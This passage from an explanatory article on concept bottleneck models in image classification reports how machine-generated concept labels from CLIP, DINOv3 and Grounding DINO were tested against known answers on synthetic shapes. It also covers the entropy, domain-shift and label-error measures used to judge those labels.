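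They also propose checking a concept list before training. The program turns an image's 100 highest concept scores into probabilities and computes their entropy, which is low when a few concepts stand out and reaches its maximum of 4.61 when all 100 are equal. For the ImageNet classes, the average entropy was 3.66 for GPT-3's concepts, 4.50 for the legal terms and 4.57 for the random strings. For the birds, it was 4.31 for the human-written attributes and 4.55 for the random strings. The measure ranks the lists correctly, but the gap is small for the birds, and a concept can stand out in an image for reasons unrelated to its name.

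### Testing the concepts against known answers

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested the concepts directly on computer-generated pictures of single objects, such as a red striped square. The concepts are shapes, colours and textures, and the 36 classes are their combinations. They trained concept scores from several sources and predicted the class in two ways. One classifier learned from the scores, so it could use any information they contained. The other applied the correct rule for turning true concepts into classes, so it worked only if each score measured its intended concept.

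| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Learned classifier | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of picture | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, very different pictures | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3, another image network | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

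The learned classifier was almost perfect in every row, so its accuracy did not reveal the poor concept labels. Grounding DINO's concept accuracy of 85% is also misleading. It rarely detected the concepts, but it was usually correct because most of them are absent from any one picture. Such networks were trained on photographs, which differ greatly from these plain shapes, so the results probably exaggerate how badly they label ordinary images. However, De Santis and colleagues' F1 score of 0.45 for the label-free CBM on the birds suggests that the problem persists on photographs.

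The table illustrates two causes. The first is a difference between the images used to learn a concept and the images the model applies it to. For example, a concept of "striped" learned from abstract patterns may not transfer to a small striped square. Schmalwasser and colleagues measure this difference by training a classifier to tell the two sets of images apart. If its error rate is ε, the estimated difference is 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right. Across their four sets of pictures, this estimate correlated above 0.9 with the actual loss of concept accuracy. It is easy to use in practice because it needs no concept labels for the new images.

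The second cause is systematic error in machine-made labels. Random mistakes largely cancel out over many images, which is why the model trained with 25% random errors did so well. But if a labelling network assigns the label "boat" whenever it detects water, the bottleneck learns to predict "boat" from water, and adding more images labelled in the same way does not help.

Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore measure how strongly the labelling errors correlate with the image network's activations. The average correlations were 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. Grounding DINO is best by this measure, but its concepts did worst with the correct rule, so the correlation is a poor guide unless the size of the errors is also known. Measuring either one requires true concept labels, so someone would have to label at least a sample of the images by hand to find out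 whether a model built without hand labelling had learned the right concepts.
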